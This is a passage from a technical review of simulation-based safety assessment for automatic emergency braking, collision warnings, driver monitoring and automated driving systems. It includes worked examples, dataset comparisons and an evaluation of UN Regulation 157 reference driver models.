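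"Untuned" is accurate for the looming threshold and the response time, which come from the separate research by Markkula and colleagues. It is less precise for the glance data and the share of non-responding drivers, which the researchers chose from plausible values without searching for the best fit. This still leaves far less room for adjustment than training a network on crash data would. A test on crashes that played no part in these choices would be stronger evidence than the match with GIDAS.

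### When a clear model is wrong

Supporters of learned generators can reply that a model may be easy to understand and still be wrong. In the brake-light model, which is simpler than the main rear-end model, the driver brakes one reaction time after the lights come on. Yet after the same correction for missing mild crashes, its mean delta-v was 22.55 km/h, almost 5 km/h higher than in GIDAS, and the expected share of people with at least serious injuries was more than twice as high.

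In the seed crash mentioned earlier, where the brake lights came on only shortly before impact, the real delta-v was about 23 km/h, but every version from the brake-light model had a delta-v between 27.5 and 33 km/h.

A clear model can also produce too few crashes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tests a new measure of danger for cars following one another. In its simulations, the following car uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car in front. The researchers copied the simulated world at a chosen moment, made the lead car brake in the copy, and checked whether the cars touched.

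In a pilot run with the default settings, the cars never collided because the formula keeps a very large gap. An analyst who used those settings as a baseline for AEB would find no crashes to prevent. The researchers then varied the settings to represent drivers from timid to aggressive, and ran 4,200 braking tests from 700 starting situations.

In both cases, someone had to compare the results with real driving or crashes to find the error, and the readable rules then made it easy to explain. The brake-light rule, for example, seems reasonable until one sees how rarely drivers in real emergencies brake in response to the lights. Transparency therefore makes validation more useful but doesn't replace it.

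### Explanations from learned methods

Researchers who build learned generators have also tried to make their results easier to explain. Some of their methods explain the generator, others the crash it produced or the system under test.

CounterScene partly explains the crash. Jing and colleagues criticise earlier generators for reproducing traffic without explaining why a scene stays safe. Their method steers only one vehicle, so an analyst knows which vehicle changed and which safety margin disappeared. But it does not explain why the driver made the mistake. The driver may have looked the wrong way, misjudged a speed or fallen asleep, and each would call for a different remedy.

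CounterScene also contains what Jing and colleagues call a causal interaction graph, which gives the network information about each pair of vehicles, such as their relative speed and the time until they would collide. The graph does not necessarily explain the generator, because the network learns to use this information through the ordinary training task of removing noise from recorded paths. It can therefore learn which movements help predict one another without learning which cause one another. For example, two drivers who brake for the same red light slow down together, although neither is reacting to the other.

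Li and colleagues explain crashes using CrashAgent, which reconstructs a crash from a written report, identifies who was responsible, and then generates a version in which the vehicle under test behaves differently and avoids the collision. This shows that one particular change would have been enough to prevent the crash, at least in the simulation. But responsibility differs from causation, since a driver with the right of way may still have been able to prevent a crash by braking. The researchers illustrate the method with examples and do not measure how often its judgements are correct.

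In CrashSim, Peng and colleagues used a language model to explain the performance of the five path planners they had tested. They gave it the planners' results on ordinary scenes and on generated crashes. It rated six abilities, including anticipating risk, responding by braking and keeping the ride stable, and suggested improvements.

For a planner trained to imitate human drivers, it found late or missing responses when the car in front slowed down, and recommended more training on such situations. For a planner based on hand-written rules, it found unstable evasive manoeuvres and recommended smoother paths.

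Such a diagnosis could save a developer a lot of time, but it is a hypothesis about the planner. Peng and colleagues report that the language model's ratings agreed well with the measured performance, as expected, since the model had used those measurements to produce them. They acknowledge that the model identifies the mechanisms behind failures only coarsely. A developer could test the diagnosis by retraining the planner as recommended and running it on the same crashes again, but Peng and colleagues report no such test.

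The diagnosis also depends on the crashes being realistic. If a generated driver brakes in a way no real driver would, the language model may correctly explain why the planner failed but still recommend a change that would prevent few real crashes. The developer would need an explanation of the generator to detect this problem, and none of these three methods provides one.

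## Assessing emergency braking, warnings and driver monitoring

How much an analyst needs to know about the driver depends on the system. Automatic emergency braking responds to the vehicles' positions and speeds, so the simulated crashes need realistic vehicle movements in the last few seconds before impact. A forward collision warning works only if the driver responds to it, so the analyst also needs to know where the driver is looking when it sounds. A driver monitoring system is meant to shorten glances away from the road, so estimating its benefit requires a model of how those glances lead to crashes.

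### AEB in the worked example

In the earlier example, a driver looking at a phone closes in on a slower car at 10 m/s, starts braking with only 5 m left, and crashes with a delta-v of about 11 km/h. Suppose the car has AEB that brakes at 9 m/s² once the cars are 1.2 s from colliding. It starts braking at a gap of 12 m and needs

10² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 5.6 m

to remove the speed difference, so the cars don't collide. The result would be the same if the driver had looked up a second later or been asleep, because AEB acts before any of these drivers would have braked.

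If the sensors take an extra 0.3 s to recognise the car ahead, braking starts at 9 m, which is still enough. If they never recognise it, the original crash happens. Delays matter more at higher closing speeds because doubling the closing speed doubles the gap at 1.2 s but quadruples the distance needed for braking. The following values are the striking car's delta-v for cars of equal mass, ignoring the time braking takes to build up.

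| Closing speed | No delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.6 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | avoided | avoided | avoided |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | avoided | avoided | 14 km/h |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | avoided | 16 km/h | 24 km/h |

The highest closing speed at which this AEB can prevent a crash is 2 × deceleration × time left when braking starts. With no delay, this is 2 × 9 m/s² × 1.2 s = 21.6 m/s, or 78 km/h. A delay of 0.3 s lowers it to 58 km/h. With no delay but a slippery road that halves the deceleration, it is 39 km/h. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the closing speeds in the baseline, and if these are too low, almost any AEB will appear highly effective.

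### Ideal and real sensors

Many simulations assume that the sensors detect everything immediately. Bärgman and colleagues cite an estimate that this may overstate the benefit of AEB by 50%, in which case a predicted avoidance rate of 60% would mean a real rate of 40%. A system that missed a third of all dangerous situations would produce this difference.

The estimate comes from *Opportunities and limitations for intersection collision intervention* (Sander, 2017), which studies cars turning across the path of oncoming traffic. Analysts can't simply apply it to rear-end crashes, where the car ahead is usually in plain view. The size of the error also depends on which crashes are analysed. In the table above, ignoring a delay of 0.3 s doesn't change the number of crashes at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s it turns a crash into an avoided one.

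Track tests can supply more realistic values. For *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) tested two recent cars for the European Commission on a Dutch proving ground. A driver approached a stationary dummy car and swerved if AEB had not acted by the last safe moment. In the standard tests, AEB always stopped the car from speeds below 40 km/h but was less reliable at higher speeds. Up to 70 km/h, it succeeded in 16 of 20 runs. A few of the failures occurred in conditions covered by the United Nations regulation on AEB.

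Four failures in 20 runs are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, and a failure was not necessarily a crash, since AEB might still have braked after the driver swerved. But the tests suggest that AEB depends on the driver more than the worked example implies. In a comparison of seven successful and five failed runs, the approach speed varied about six times as much in the failed ones. The test drivers also had to steer as little as possible, because a car may treat steering as a sign that the driver is in control and hold back the braking. A simulated AEB that responds only to gap and speed would brake in some situations where a real one would not.

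### Crashes made from near-crashes

Many countries have no detailed crash reconstructions, but researchers can record ordinary traffic almost anywhere. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe, 2022) tested whether such recordings could replace crash data for assessing AEB.

They simulated 131 crashes from SHRP2 near-crashes and 378 from highD, a set of drone recordings of everyday traffic on German motorways. In each case, they kept the lead car's recorded movements and made the following car continue at constant speed from the moment the lead car braked at 1 m/s², as if the driver were asleep. They compared these crashes with 134 reconstructed rear-end crashes on German motorways from GIDAS.

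They then added two versions of AEB to all three sets. The early version brakes when hard braking is about to become the only way to stop in time. To reduce unnecessary braking, the late version waits as long as the driver could still comfortably steer around the other car.

| Source of crashes | Crashes | Avoided with early AEB | Avoided with late AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes (GIDAS) | 134 | 84% | 75% |
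| Near-crashes (SHRP2) | 131 | 91% | 85% |
| Everyday driving (highD) | 378 | 97% | 89% |

With the early version, 16% of the real crashes remain but only 3% of those generated from everyday driving, so a developer using highD would expect less than a fifth as many remaining crashes. The main reason is the closing speed, which at the start of the event was at most 10 km/h in 13% of the GIDAS crashes, 75% of those from SHRP2 and 89% of those from highD. In many real motorway crashes, a fast car catches up with a much slower or stationary one, whereas in recordings of ordinary traffic, one car usually follows another at about the same speed until the one in front brakes.

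The artificial crashes are too mild even though their drivers never brake. Giving these drivers realistic reactions would make the individual crashes even milder, so a better driver model alone would not correct the severity.

Near-crashes were more useful for comparing the two versions. Replacing the early version with the late one increased the number of remaining crashes by 55% in GIDAS and by 66% in the near-crash set. With everyday driving, the number almost quadrupled. A developer with only near-crashes could therefore have estimated the relative increase in crashes from the late version fairly well, but not the number of injuries that either version would prevent.

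Olleja and colleagues (2022) concluded that near-crashes could complement crash data if analysts used them with great care. In *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, Olleja (2024) discouraged generating crashes from either near-crashes or everyday driving. This stricter advice is right for estimating total benefit. The 2022 results suggest that such crashes may still be useful for comparing designs, although they cover only two versions of AEB.

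Some of the difference between the datasets comes from road type, speed and injury severity rather than from near-crashes as such. The SHRP2 events come from all kinds of American roads, mostly at lower speeds, while the GIDAS crashes all happened on motorways and injured someone. Including crashes without injuries would probably raise the 84% avoidance rate, because AEB prevents mild crashes more easily.

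Near-crashes also include dangerous situations that drivers resolved themselves, which crash records lack. When Olleja and colleagues ran the early version on the original near-crashes, with the drivers' real braking, it intervened in 28 of 131. The late version intervened in about 25, so waiting for the driver to steer prevented few interventions. Some of the 28 interventions may have been justified, since the situations were dangerous. In the 378 events from everyday driving, both versions intervened only four times, always in slow-moving traffic jams.

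### What AEB has achieved on the road

Results from real traffic are now available for comparison, and *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. The largest study, published in 2025 by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and US government agencies, matched 98 million vehicles to crash records from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. In 2025, American insurance researchers also reported a reduction of 50%. Hu and Cicchino (2025) found a smaller reduction of 36% at intersections with traffic lights.

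Nobody knows exactly how far each of the 98 million vehicles drove in traffic where AEB could have helped, so PARTS compared crashes that AEB should prevent with crashes that it shouldn't affect. Suppose cars without AEB hit another car from behind 200 times and were hit from behind 200 times, while cars with AEB hit another car from behind 100 times and were hit from behind 200 times. Because both groups were hit from behind equally often, they were probably exposed to similar traffic, so AEB appears to have halved the crashes it targets. This correction is imperfect, because cars with AEB tend to be newer and may differ in other ways.

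The 84% avoidance rate in the GIDAS simulations is much higher than these field results. The simulations and field studies cover different roads and crashes, so the gap does not directly measure simulation error. But most of the known differences between simulated and real AEB would make the simulated rate higher. The simulated systems detected every car and always had full braking power, whereas real sensors miss some cars and real roads can be slippery. Cicchino and Zuby (2019) found that snow, ice and speed limits of at least 70 mph were more common in the rear-end crashes that cars with AEB still caused. The worked example also predicts failures in these conditions.

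Earlier predictions were sometimes far too low. Kusano and Gabler (2012) simulated 1,396 American rear-end crashes and predicted that warnings and automatic braking would prevent only 3% to 8% of them, but would reduce the number of drivers with at least moderate injuries by 29% to 50%. In their simulations, automatic braking began just 0.45 s before impact and slowed the car at about 6 m/s². With those values, AEB in the worked example would start braking at 4.5 m and reduce the impact speed from 10 to 6.8 m/s, making the crash milder but not preventing it. The prediction was thus partly correct for a much weaker system than those now on the road, and field results can test a simulation only if the real and simulated systems are similar.

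Field data provide less evidence on how much AEB reduces the severity of the crashes it does not prevent. In 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas, Anowar and colleagues found no association between warnings or AEB and the probability that either driver was injured. AEB could still have made some of these crashes milder. It prevents mild crashes more easily, so the remaining crashes are more severe on the whole, which could hide any reduction in their severity. A simulation avoids this problem by comparing the same crashes with and without AEB.

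### Warnings depend on where the driver is looking

A forward collision warning relies on the driver to respond, which AEB doesn't. Bärgman and colleagues cite evidence that drivers don't usually brake in direct response to a warning, except in laboratory experiments where researchers have told them to. The warning makes them look at the road, and they brake when they see the danger.

In the track tests, the typical warning sounded about a second before AEB braked. In the worked example, the warning would sound at a gap of 22 m. The driver needs 8.3 m of that gap to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², which leaves just under 1.4 s to respond. A driver who looks up after half a second and starts braking half a second later avoids the crash. If the driver takes 1.5 s to respond, the cars collide with a delta-v of about 7 km/h.

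The estimated benefit of a warning can depend heavily on how drivers are assumed to respond. Suppose that in 100 crashes, 60 drivers were looking away, 30 were watching the road but following too closely, and 10 were asleep. Suppose the warning always comes early enough for a driver who responds. If every driver brakes when it sounds, the warning prevents all 100 crashes. If it only makes drivers look at the road, it prevents 60, because 30 were already looking and the sleeping drivers don't react. If it also wakes half of the sleeping drivers in time, it prevents 65.

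Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, found large differences of this kind only between models based on different ideas about how drivers respond. For AEB, the choice of driver model made little difference. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only 34 crashes, most of them mild, but the contrast is what one would expect from how the two systems work.

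Boda (2017) points out in *Driver interaction with vulnerable road users* that some earlier simulations modelled the driver only as a chosen reaction time. Analysts can use such a model to calculate what happens if a driver brakes one second after a warning, but not whether the driver needed the warning. A developer who relied on it might choose an earlier warning to gain time for drivers who were already watching the road. Those drivers would benefit little, and more false alarms could irritate them.

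Field results can help rule out unrealistic driver models. Cicchino (2017) found 27% fewer rear-end crashes among American cars with a warning alone, 43% fewer with AEB alone and 50% fewer with both. A driver model that predicted that warnings prevent nearly all rear-end crashes would be hard to reconcile with these figures. But several models could predict a 27% reduction, and police reports rarely record where the driver was looking, so field data alone can't show which model is right.

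### Two ideal monitoring systems

A driver monitoring system acts earlier than a warning, by prompting drivers to look back at the road before a conflict arises. Bärgman and colleagues used their rear-end model to simulate two ideal versions, which removed all glances away from the road longer than either 3 s or 2 s.

In the worked example, the driver looks away for at least 4 s. With a 3 s limit, the glance could continue for at most 3 s past the looming threshold. The driver would then start braking at a gap of 15 m or more, where a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² would prevent the crash. With a 2 s limit, 2 m/s² would be enough.

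To simulate the systems, the researchers removed the long glances from the SHRP2 data and scaled up the probabilities of the shorter ones, so that drivers still watched the road about 80% of the time.

| | No monitoring | 3 s limit | 2 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | – | 37% | 51% |
| Mean delta-v of remaining crashes | 13.6 km/h | 10.5 km/h | 10.1 km/h |
| Seed crashes that still produce any crash | 103 | 93 | 73 |

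In the crashes that still occurred with the 2 s limit, the average risk of at least serious injury was almost 50% lower than in the original set. The 3 s limit reduced it nearly as much, so most of the reduction in severity came from removing the rare glances longer than 3 s.

These figures show what perfect monitoring might achieve, and they are probably too high for a real system. No real system can stop every driver from looking away for longer than the limit, because drivers need time to respond to a prompt, and some will ignore it or switch the system off. If monitoring worked perfectly for half of all drivers and not at all for the rest, the avoidance rates would be half as high.

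The researchers calculated the avoidance rates only from combinations of glances and braking, so the rates also leave out drivers who never respond. If such drivers cause 10% of crashes, as assumed in the model, and the system does not help them, the rates fall from 37% to 33% and from 51% to 46%. A system that also detected sleepiness might prevent some of these crashes, but the researchers did not simulate one.

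Much of the estimated benefit comes from seeds that produce crashes only when the driver glances away for a long time. A seed with no remaining crashes counts as 100% avoided in the average across seeds. With the 2 s limit, 30 seeds have no remaining crashes, and they contribute 29 of the 51 percentage points of estimated benefit. If some of the real drivers in these cases were asleep rather than looking away, a limit on glances would not have prevented their crashes.

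Drivers may also already avoid some of the glances that the simulated systems remove, and a monitoring system can't prevent crashes by removing glances that drivers would not have made. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) reports that drivers look away less often and for less time as the time to collision gets shorter, but adapt only modestly to the risk of following closely. The rear-end model's assumption that glances don't depend on the traffic is therefore less of a problem for close following than Bärgman and colleagues expected, but it remains doubtful when one car is closing in on another.

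The simulated drivers look away for as much time in total as before, but in shorter glances. This simplification underestimates how many crashes a system would prevent if it also reduced the total time. However, Bärgman and colleagues note that a long glance away from the road ahead is sometimes necessary for safety, so preventing it could cause harm.

The researchers suggest replacing the ideal glances with real ones, recorded with and without a monitoring system in otherwise similar conditions. The rest of the model could stay the same. The recordings would have to be long enough to include rare glances.

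### Several systems in one car

The benefits of these systems can overlap, so adding them together can overstate the total. Suppose AEB prevents 50% of crashes and monitoring prevents 37%. A car with both would avoid 50% if AEB already prevents every crash that monitoring would, and 87% if the two never prevent the same crash. For a new car with AEB, the right baseline for assessing monitoring is therefore the crashes that happen despite AEB.

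Driver assistance can also change how drivers behave. Adaptive cruise control keeps the car at a set distance from the one ahead, which may encourage drivers to look away for longer. *Holistic assessment of driver assistance systems* (Victor and Bärgman, 2019) simulated both effects together in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and found that the benefit of warnings and AEB may almost completely outweigh the harm from longer glances, even when the systems sometimes fail.

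How far this holds depends on how well AEB works. Suppose longer glances would double the number of crashes from 100 to 200. If AEB avoids 84% of them, as in the GIDAS simulations, 32 remain and the combination is clearly beneficial. If it avoids only 50%, 100 remain and there is no benefit. The field estimates already include the effect of any carelessness that AEB itself has caused, but they don't cover the effect of drivers also relying on cruise control and steering assistance.

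Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash either. Bärgman and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which about 30% of the drivers had their eyes on the road but still crashed into an object ahead because they expected the car to avoid it. A model that treats every driver looking ahead as ready to brake would miss these crashes, as would a monitoring system that checks only gaze direction.

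### What a learned generator can contribute

For assessing AEB, it could be enough for a learned generator to produce the right gaps, speeds and braking in the last seconds, even if it doesn't model why a driver brakes late. The 2017 simulations suggest this because the driver model had little influence on their results. Because learned traffic reacts to the tested car, the analyst can also see whether preventing one collision causes another.

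A learned generator trained on everyday driving may produce too few crashes in which a car approaches slow or stationary traffic at high speed. AEB would then appear to prevent nearly every crash. Olleja and colleagues did not test a learned generator, but their highD crashes had this weakness. Weighting by closing speed would help only if the generator produced some crashes at the high speeds where AEB fails.

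If a generator that directs vehicles towards a collision keeps doing so after AEB brakes, the other vehicle may change course and hit the tested car anyway, and AEB will look less effective than it is. The generator should therefore stop directing vehicles towards a collision before AEB can intervene, so that they respond as ordinary traffic would. NeuralNDE moves its vehicles every 0.4 s, during which a gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by 4 m, so an analyst would need shorter time steps to test when AEB should start braking.

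For warnings, the generator would also need recordings of where drivers were looking and how they responded when a warning sounded. Drone and roadside recordings contain neither. For driver monitoring, it would need recordings of glances with and without the system, and of the traffic around the car, to learn how drivers adapt their glances to the situation. Bärgman and colleagues consider it far from obvious how to assess such systems with a baseline without explicit glances.

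Combining methods would require less new data. A learned generator could control the surrounding traffic, while a driver model with explicit glances controlled the car equipped with the warning or monitoring system. The analyst could shorten a glance and see how the driver and the traffic respond. The glance model would still have to account for how drivers adapt to the traffic, and the analyst would have to check that the two parts together produce realistic crashes.

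## Assessing automated driving systems

AEB, warnings and driver monitoring help a human driver. An ADS replaces the driver and chooses the speed, lane and following distance for the whole trip, so it may never enter the situation in which a human driver crashed. It may also create new dangers, for example by stopping where nobody expects it to, and other road users will react to whatever it does.

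Olleja distinguishes crash avoidance, an immediate action such as braking when two vehicles are already on a collision path, from conflict avoidance, which means acting early enough to stay off a collision path. AEB does only the first, while an ADS does both.

### What can go wrong in a replay

Suppose a human driver approaches a side road at 20 m/s. A van pulls out without its driver looking, and the two vehicles collide five seconds into the recording. The analyst replaces the human driver with an ADS that keeps to the speed limit of 15 m/s, while the van follows its recorded path. After five seconds the ADS is 25 m short of the van's path, and it gets there 1.7 s later. The van, moving at 5 m/s, needs only about 1.4 s to clear the lane, so the ADS avoids the crash even if its sensors never detected the van.

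Much of the ADS's apparent success in preventing this crash comes from timing. Two vehicles collide only if they are in the same place at the same moment, so almost any change of speed prevents a recorded crash. On other days a van pulls out 1.7 s later, just behind the human driver, but the slower ADS would be arriving at that moment. A crash database doesn't contain these events because they are harmless for the human driver. Driving more slowly does help, by leaving more time to brake and making any impact milder. To measure these benefits, the analyst should vary when the van pulls out.

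There could also be a taxi 20 m behind, also travelling at 20 m/s. The replayed taxi gains 5 m on the ADS every second and hits it after 4 s, before either reaches the side road. The analyst would blame the ADS for a crash that a real taxi driver would almost certainly have prevented by slowing down. Deleting the taxi doesn't solve the problem, because a real driver might well hit an ADS that braked hard for no visible reason. The simulation needs a taxi driver who usually responds in time but occasionally fails to.

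### Conflicts that the system creates

The number of crashes is the number of conflicts multiplied by the probability that a conflict ends in a crash. An automated driving system (ADS) can change both, and it can add new kinds of conflict. The following figures are invented and are for the same distance driven.

| | Conflicts | Share ending in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
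| ADS, in the kinds of conflict humans have | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| ADS, in new kinds of conflict | 800 | 1% | 8 |

If an analyst puts the ADS into conflicts that human drivers had, the crash probability falls from 2% to 0.5%, a reduction of 75%. Counting the conflicts that the ADS never enters raises the estimated reduction to 87.5%. But the ADS has 10.5 crashes in total, compared with 20 for human drivers, so the true reduction is 47.5%.

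New conflicts might arise when an automated car brakes for a car that is only drifting within its lane, or hesitates halfway through a turn. An analyst can't tell from human crash records how common these conflicts are, and has to run the actual driving software through long stretches of ordinary simulated traffic and see what happens around it. Wimmer and colleagues classify this as approach C. The result depends heavily on how the simulated people behave.

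### Human models as traffic and as the standard

In assessing an ADS, models of human drivers can simulate the other road users or serve as the standard that the ADS has to meet.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) stresses that the other road users in a simulation need more than human-like paths. The replayed taxi follows a path that a human drove, but it does not react to the ADS. Simulated road users also need to make human mistakes, because otherwise the simulation never tests how the ADS handles such mistakes.

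The reference driver that sets the standard should make few mistakes. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to a report for the Department for Transport by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues. The 2023 survey takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean handling critical situations well. It adds that a reference driver can be too careful, because an ADS that matched it would be too hesitant to be useful.

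A driver model that works well for simulating surrounding traffic can therefore be a poor reference for judging the ADS, and vice versa. The ADS would face too few dangerous situations if all the surrounding drivers were careful and competent. If it were compared with an average driver, the standard would be lower because some drivers look at their phones.

Many reference drivers also cover only crash avoidance. Suppose a child steps out 10 m in front of an ADS travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h). The ADS responds in 0.3 s, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the child at 13 km/h. A reference driver with the same initial speed and braking but a 0.8 s response hits the child at 36 km/h, so the ADS passes easily. But a careful driver who had seen a school and a row of parked cars might have been doing 6 m/s (22 km/h) and, with the same response time and braking as the reference driver, would have stopped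 3 m before the child. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, makes this argument about a crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica. He thinks the vehicle should be judged on whether it was driving cautiously enough for the setting, not on how fast it reacted.

### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. It divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. The situations are a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. The system must prevent any collision that a simulated competent and careful human driver could have prevented. As guidance for deciding which collisions are preventable, the regulation offers two driver models, both of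 which can brake but not steer.

In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if the cars are less than 2 s from colliding. Braking builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 s.

The delay is the same however fast the other car moves across. If it moves sideways at a constant speed, then by the time braking can start it has moved

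0.375 m + 1.15 s × sideways speed.

For a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide, this gives the following values.

| Sideways speed | Distance moved before braking can start | Width of the car already in the driver's lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.53 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.68 m | all of it |

The second model, the fuzzy safety model, looks ahead. The driver sees a possible collision if the other car is moving closer sideways, is slower, and

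sideways gap ÷ sideways speed < (distance ahead + both car lengths) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s.

The left side is the time until the other car reaches the driver's path, and the right side is roughly the time the driver needs to get completely past it. How hard the driver brakes then depends on two distances. With u for the driver's speed and w for the other car's, both in m/s, they are

safe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

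unsafe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7).

The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the gap and compares the result with these distances. The driver doesn't brake if the result is above the safe distance, brakes at 4 m/s² if it is below the unsafe distance, and brakes proportionally in between. A second calculation raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 m/s and a car 60 m ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. Both cars are 4.5 m long, and the sideways gap between them is 1.7 m. The right side of the first formula is 69/5 + 0.1 = 13.9 s. If the other car drifts towards the driver's lane at only 0.15 m/s, the left side is 11.3 s, which counts as a possible collision in the model. The safe distance is 70.3 m and the unsafe distance is 42.3 m. The gap minus the margin is 58 m, so the modelled driver brakes at 4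 × (70.3 − 58)/(70.3 − 42.3) ≈ 1.8 m/s². Most people would not brake for a car that far ahead drifting slightly within its own lane.

### Testing them against real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a slower car had cut in abruptly. They excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event and drivers who had steered to avoid the other car. In each event, they replaced the real driver's braking with each model's braking.

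| | Real drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking (median) | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked earlier than the real driver | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the real driver | – | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | – | 4 | 0 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision without braking, so the first model failed in 3 of the 24 that needed a response. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which is when the fixed delay does the most harm. The second model braked more than 2 s before the real driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

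Near-crashes are a biased test because they include only events in which the human driver avoided a crash, so any model that differs from those drivers can only do worse on collisions. The bias is probably small here, since only three of the 685 cut-ins that Olleja and colleagues started from were crashes.

Another bias, which matters more for the second model, is that SHRP2 identified these events by signs such as hard braking, so it would have missed drivers who saw the cut-in coming and slowed down gently. These are presumably the careful drivers that the regulation is meant to describe. The second model's braking 0.7 s earlier than drivers in near-crashes is therefore weak evidence that it is too cautious. Better evidence comes from ordinary traffic. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas and colleagues (2022) applied both models to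 drone recordings of German motorways, and the second model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. The same bias strengthens the criticism of the first model, which braked later than even the drivers who had near-crashes.

The two errors have opposite effects on approval. If the reference driver reacts too slowly, some collisions that ordinary drivers prevent will be classed as unpreventable, and an ADS that has those collisions could still pass. If the reference driver brakes at the slightest drift, it may avoid collisions in cut-ins where no human could, and the ADS then has to do better than a careful human. An ADS that copied this behaviour could also surprise the drivers behind it and create new conflicts.

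Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways. This agrees with research on rear-end conflicts by Markkula and colleagues, who found that drivers respond faster when a situation becomes dangerous more quickly.

### A driver who acts on surprise

The 2024 rear-end crash model could not serve as a reference driver for cut-ins, because it describes only a car ahead in the same lane and a driver who only brakes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer theory-based model that simulates both braking and steering with one set of rules in three kinds of conflict. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means making progress, staying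 in the lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering, and above all not crashing.

The simulated driver repeats these steps every 0.2 s.

1. Observe how large the other vehicle appears and how fast its image is growing. Growth below a threshold is invisible, so the driver can't tell at once that a distant car has begun to brake.
2. Imagine 75 possible futures for the other vehicle over the next 6 s. At first, these mostly assume that it will follow the rules, for example by staying in its lane. Once it breaks a rule, the driver stops relying on that assumption.
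3. Compare the expected outcome of the current plan with the best possible outcome. The difference is the surprise.
4. Add the surprise to a running total. While the total is below 1, keep the current plan.
5. When the total reaches 1, search for a new plan. The driver considers 100 candidates in each of ten rounds, and each round concentrates on plans similar to the best tenth of the previous one.

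The running total follows

new total = old total + λ × surprise,

where λ sets how quickly the driver reacts. If a mild conflict adds 0.1 per step, the driver makes a new plan after ten steps, or 2 s. If a severe one adds 0.25, it takes four steps, or 0.8 s. The response time thus depends on the situation, which is what the first UN model lacks.

The search looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy. This is the sum over the next 6 s of

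−(how well the outcome matches the driver's preferences) − (how much the driver expects to learn).

In one simulation, two cars travelled at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s, and the one in front braked hard. The driver behind needed 0.6 s to perceive the braking and another 0.6 s for the surprise to build up. Moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake took 0.2 s, so the rear car began to slow 1.4 s after the car in front.

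### How well the model fits

Schumann and colleagues first simulated a lead car braking suddenly, running the scenario 896 times. Response times increased with the gap between the cars, closely matching a summary of earlier experiments. The simulated driver mostly braked at low speed and tended to steer as well at high speed, but there is too little human data to check the exact proportions.

In the second scenario, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at one of three angles. The researchers compared the model with a driving-simulator study in Leeds with 21 or 22 responses per angle. Both people and the model mostly escaped by steering towards the opposite lane at the steep angle and towards the roadside at the shallow angle. At the medium angle, neither way out looked safe until it was too late, and most people crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of runs at that angle. It reproduced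 the timing of steering less well. At the shallow angle, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

The third scenario came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. In one version the car had been waiting at the line, and in the other it turned without stopping. Participants usually avoided the first car and often hit the second, and the model did the same. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 s of the participants'.

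The parameters were fitted, unlike those of the rear-end model. Of the 26 parameters that Schumann and colleagues list as most important, they took 12 from earlier work and adjusted 13 by hand until the model behaved like people in the first two scenarios. The results in those scenarios are therefore weak evidence for the theory. The third scenario is a real test because the researchers kept the same values. They did write the relevant traffic rule into the model separately for each scenario, but they used no response times from Guelph to choose the settings. The results are sensitive to two of the fitted values, λ and the penalty for a collision. Moderate changes to λ can shift response times by whole seconds.

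Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see which ones it needs.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Gradual build-up of surprise | Responds much too fast and always avoids the car that drives through the red light |
| Uncertainty about the other car's path | Avoids every collision in the second and third scenarios |
| Expectation that others follow the rules | Avoids nearly every collision at the junction, but drives far too timidly in normal traffic |
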